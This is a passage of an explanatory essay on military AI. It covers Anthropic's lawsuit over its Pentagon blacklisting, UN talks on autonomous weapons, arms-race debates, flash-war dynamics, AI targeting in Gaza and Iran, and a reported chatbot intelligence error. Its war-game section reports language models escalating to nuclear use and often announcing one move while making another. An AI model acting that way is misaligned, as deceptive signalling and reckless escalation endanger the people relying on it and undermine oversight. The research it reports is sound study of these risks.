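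Because Hegseth had used two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive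 in three major cases since 2018.

The judges were deciding how freely the government can choose its suppliers, and none ruled on whether autonomous weapons are a good idea. Both sides relied on the fact that nobody can fully predict what these models will do. Anthropic saw this as a reason to keep them out of autonomous weapons, while the majority saw it as a reason to let the Pentagon avoid a supplier that might restrain them. Cameron's sentence also applies to companies here. When one holds back, the government can turn to another, so a single firm's restraint does little to slow the state.

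### Attempts at restraint

Two days after Cameron's interview, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

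*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, follows the draft almost hour by hour through the last night of talks. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, supporters had given up the word "protocol" but still hoped to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, states had dropped them and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force they left open. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the title, and both had weakened the text earlier, but in Løvold's account only Russia held out in the final hours.

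ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass "half full or half empty." Half empty seems more accurate, because Guterres's deadline will pass without a treaty and the countries with the most to give up keep a veto over the next two years of talks. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A similar treaty could make autonomous weapons less respectable and harder to use alongside allies, but the main rivals would still face the same choice as before.

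The summits on responsible military AI have produced only non-binding declarations, and even these have lost support. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the first declaration at The Hague in February 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in September 2024. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters there that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries did not.

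### The case against the nuclear comparison

Some scholars think "arms race" is the wrong term for military competition in AI. The best known is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. He argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that no such race existed. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose arsenals or military budgets grow abnormally fast in response to each other. The nuclear race easily qualifies, as the American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs in 1945 to about 31,000 warheads in 1967.

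AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the engine than a nuclear warhead, and a country can lead in it without being better armed. The presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a 2019 debate that the United States was losing "the AI arms race to China." Foreign Policy (2019) noted that his evidence was China's access to data and its investment in research, which are weak evidence of military strength. Much of the technology is also commercial and crosses borders easily, unlike nuclear warheads. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's freely available Llama model for intelligence work. Three days later Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies.

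In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition," won by whichever military can reorganize itself to use the technology. Replicator's missed target supports his view, because the Pentagon had the money and still struggled to get the drones. His budget figure is less certain, since the $13.4 billion for 2026 was a little over 1 percent of the total request, but the $54 billion for 2027 would be nearly 4 percent. Private companies also pay most of the cost of developing AI, so a military can gain a great deal from it while spending little.

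By the strict definition, Scharre was right in 2021, but the American budget has since made his position harder to defend. Cameron's looser sense of the term doesn't require abnormal growth. The United States has openly been building faster because of China, and China has probably been doing the same in response. The motive is similar to that of the nuclear race, but almost everything else is different, including how feasible it is to count what the other side has.

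Scharre never thought military AI was safe just because there was no true arms race. He argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger was less falling behind than believing there was a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. The table of payoffs also applies here if "test thoroughly" replaces "refrain" and "deploy early" replaces "build." Each side can gain a few months by skipping tests, but if both skip them, neither gets ahead and both have worse weapons. Skipping tests doesn't require a larger budget, so spending figures would not show it.

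Washington shows signs of being in an arms race. Hegseth argued in his January 2026 AI strategy that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In May 2025 he had cut about half the staff of the office that oversees the testing of new weapons, though he gave efficiency as the reason and did not mention China. Scharre told TIME that accidents with weaponized AI "will happen." He admitted that most national-security experts cared more about staying ahead than about this risk.

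## Could fighting become too fast for people to stop?

Cameron's second claim was that computers might fight a battle too fast for people to intervene or de-escalate. This scenario depends on two automated systems reacting to each other. One side's system detects what looks like an attack and fires. The other side's system detects the shot and fires back, which sets off the first system again. The exchange can continue without human action, and the fighting will be well under way before an officer can find out whether the first alarm was real.

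Suppose two opposing systems each respond to the other's fire in 2 seconds, and an officer takes 5 minutes to review the first shot. Before the review ends, the two sides will have fired 150 shots, 75 each. If the officer then concludes that the first shot was a mistake, it hardly matters, because the enemy has already fired 75 real shots in response.

Whether a fight grows depends on whether each reply is bigger or smaller than the move before it, not on speed alone. If every reply is 5 percent bigger, the 150th move would be more than 1,400 times the size of the first, assuming the weapons didn't run out. The exchange would almost have died out by then if every reply were 5 percent smaller. Speed takes away people's chance to notice which of these is happening and respond.

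If both sides require a person to approve every move, and each approval takes 5 minutes, the same 150 moves take twelve and a half hours, which is long enough for two presidents to telephone each other. Even one side's approval rule would slow the exchange if the other side's system only reacted, since that system would have to wait for each move. But an enemy who is really attacking doesn't have to wait. It could fire every 2 seconds and get off 150 shots before the first reply, and a commander has good reason to fear that. Navies faced this problem decades ago and fitted warships with guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

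Five minutes is a reasonable estimate for people under stress. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how a staff lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly markings on what the Navy had taken for an enemy missile, and how a voice on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. AI had nothing to do with the mistake, but the incident shows how long people can take to stop firing even when everyone involved wants to stop.

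### What slows a battle down

Most weapons take much longer than 2 seconds to arrive. A long-range nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and the propeller-driven attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities take more than five hours to fly 1,000 kilometers. Ammunition also runs out. An American destroyer can carry about 90 missiles and normally returns to port to reload, so the 75 moves in the example would nearly empty it.

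These delays help less than they seem to. A system that reacts to a launch doesn't have to wait for the missile to land, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight. Broken communications can slow an army that waits for orders from headquarters, but they also give it a reason to buy weapons that don't need orders. Some kinds of fighting don't have these delays, including cyberattacks, radio jamming and defense against missiles at close range. The kind of battle Cameron describes is easiest to imagine there, in bursts of seconds or minutes. It is hard to imagine a land war lasting months that no one has time to stop, although a short burst could start such a war.

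### The flash crash

The best real case of automated systems driving each other out of control comes from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, according to a joint report American regulators published that September, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds, these traders traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

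The price of the contract fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes before a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon rose. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, a few of them to one cent, and the exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades. Economists still disagree about how much the fund's program was to blame, but the pause clearly helped by giving buyers a moment to return, even though it was far too short for anyone to think the situation through.

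No authority can halt two armies the way the exchange halted trading. The exchange handled every order for that contract, and the traders had accepted its rules in advance. A trader also loses nothing to a rival during a halt that binds both, whereas an army that pauses alone may be destroyed. And no one can undo the deaths afterward. Paul Scharre, the skeptic about the AI arms race, has warned for years of a "flash war" for these reasons. Each side could still build limits into its own weapons, such as a maximum number of shots before a person has to step in. These limits would be worth having, but an enemy who learned them could plan around them.

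### Choosing targets in Gaza and Iran

So far, armies have mostly used AI to speed up the work that comes before an attack. In early 2021, Israel introduced Gospel, a program that searches intelligence data and suggests targets. A second program, Lavender, suggests people to target. An intelligence officer who had used both told Kellman and Bahr that Lavender scores a person from 0 to 100 by how likely he is to be a militant. People then decide whether to attack.

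How carefully people make these decisions is disputed. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that early in the war the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, compared with more than 3,000 hours at five minutes each.

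The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It says its analysts examine each target independently, together with senior officers, and weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians. The contrary accounts came from only six officers, all anonymous, but they agreed on the main points. If they are accurate, a human was in the loop but contributed very little. The military has not published records that would show how long reviews took.

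The American campaign against Iran raised the same question in 2026. Military Times, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, though many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some of the list before the war. One strike in late February hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that the main failures investigators found were that someone missed an analyst's note and that computer systems did not share data. Both failures can happen without AI, but they are more likely when a staff has to get through a thousand targets in a day.

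In Gaza and Iran, people chose to start each attack, and commanders could have halted the bombing at any time. Neither enemy had an automated system firing back every 2 seconds. But commanders lost, or gave up, the time to check. That has already killed people, and it is a different danger from the one Cameron described.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine comes closer to what Cameron described. On most of Ukraine's "AI drones," a pilot watching a video feed picks a target and locks on to it, and software steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian forces had used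 small swarms more than 100 times. After a person approved an attack, the drones in a swarm coordinated with one another to set when each would strike. In 2026 *Military Times* still called the targeting systems at the front "semi-autonomous."

A drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose is not quite an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't select the target. Once jamming cuts the radio link, though, the pilot can't call off the attack. Cameron expected people to lose control of the fighting because they were too slow, but in Ukraine the cause is jamming.

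The next step would be to let the drone choose its own target, which some developers want for the same practical reason. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the American military's second-highest-ranking officer, called this kind of problem "the Terminator conundrum." Kellman and Bahr explain that the technology may make life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. Ten years later, people still haven't agreed on them, as the UN talks in Geneva showed.

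### War games with language models

Researchers have also put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024). In each game, eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional nation for 14 turns. Every turn, they chose from 27 actions, from waiting or negotiating to a nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten games for each combination, or about 150 in all.

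All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways the team found hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. It justified one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." That version was never meant to advise anyone, so the finished models' milder escalation is the more useful result.

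Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a more demanding game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do, then chose its actual move from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. The models reduced the violence at times, but none surrendered or gave way, and they often announced one thing and did another.

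Payne found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. If that holds for other models, shortening the time for a decision could change the advice they give and leave people less time to question it.

There are good reasons not to read the 95 percent figure as a forecast. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three. The researcher writes the crisis and the list of options, and players may choose nuclear options more often when the list has many of them. The models also faced no real consequences, and may have treated the game as fiction, where crises usually get worse.

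*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) is the closest thing to a check against humans. It compared how more than 200 national security experts and language models simulating teams of such experts responded to a fictional US–China crisis. The two groups broadly agreed, but many of their specific choices differed, and the models could be more aggressive. A simulation can show that a model is not reliably cautious, which is enough to rule out trusting it with weapons on its own. But since even the experts were playing a game, the results don't show what a general would do with a model's advice while real cities were at risk. No government is known to have let a language model decide on a nuclear launch.

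### Nuclear decisions

People who argue for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons usually cite Stanislav Petrov. On September 26, 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning center when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. In less than five minutes he decided that the alarm was false and reported it as a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

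Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. He later put his confidence at about 50–50, and another officer might have passed the warning on. His case is therefore weaker evidence for human judgment than people often claim. Still, his best argument was about what an American president would plausibly do, which no sensor measured. Cameron told *Rolling Stone* that it would take a superintelligence to handle a decision in so short a time, but Petrov needed only a reason to doubt his screen and enough time to think of it.

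On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." It was the first time the two countries had said this together. The statement is useful because a government that later automated its launch decision would be publicly breaking its word. But it isn't a treaty, doesn't provide for inspections, and doesn't define "human control." Russia, which has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, was not a party to it.

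The statement also covers only the final decision. AI could still read the satellite data, estimate whether an attack was under way and recommend a reply, and a president with ten minutes to decide might have no other information. A person would make the decision, as the statement requires, but would base it on an analysis that no person had checked. The statement also doesn't cover conventional weapons, even though an automated clash at sea could lead the two countries to a nuclear decision.

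### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on September 18, and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarizes it in full. CNN had four sources, and two said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the intelligence more closely, found that it was wrong and called off the operation.

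An analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the military's elite units, had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely. It looked like any other report, so readers had no obvious reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own.

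Officials have not publicly confirmed or disputed any of this. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A defense official told Ornedo (2026) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

Other coverage adds little corroboration. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) is a commentary in The Intercept based on CNN's report, and *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) collects Chinese analysts' reactions for the state-run *Global Times*, also citing CNN. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender noted in *The Guardian* on October 1 that no other major outlet had verified the story. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) quotes them under a headline that dates the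 incident to September instead of spring. Four sources gave experienced reporters the same account, which is decent evidence that the incident happened, but everything known about it still comes from CNN.

If the account is right, this incident differed from the battle Cameron described. China had no automated system reacting to the American one, and people had time to check the intelligence and stop the operation. The chatbot's error got as far as it did because a person passed it on. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Schuler reports that American military and intelligence organizations have no single standard for verifying what AI produces, so the next check may depend on someone happening to be suspicious.

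The claim that the incident "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and Biddle goes further, writing that it "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species." Something similar happened in 1993 without any AI. American intelligence agencies were convinced that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and the US Navy shadowed it for weeks. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious and Washington refused to apologize, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that search, and in 1993 the two governments had several weeks to argue about it first.
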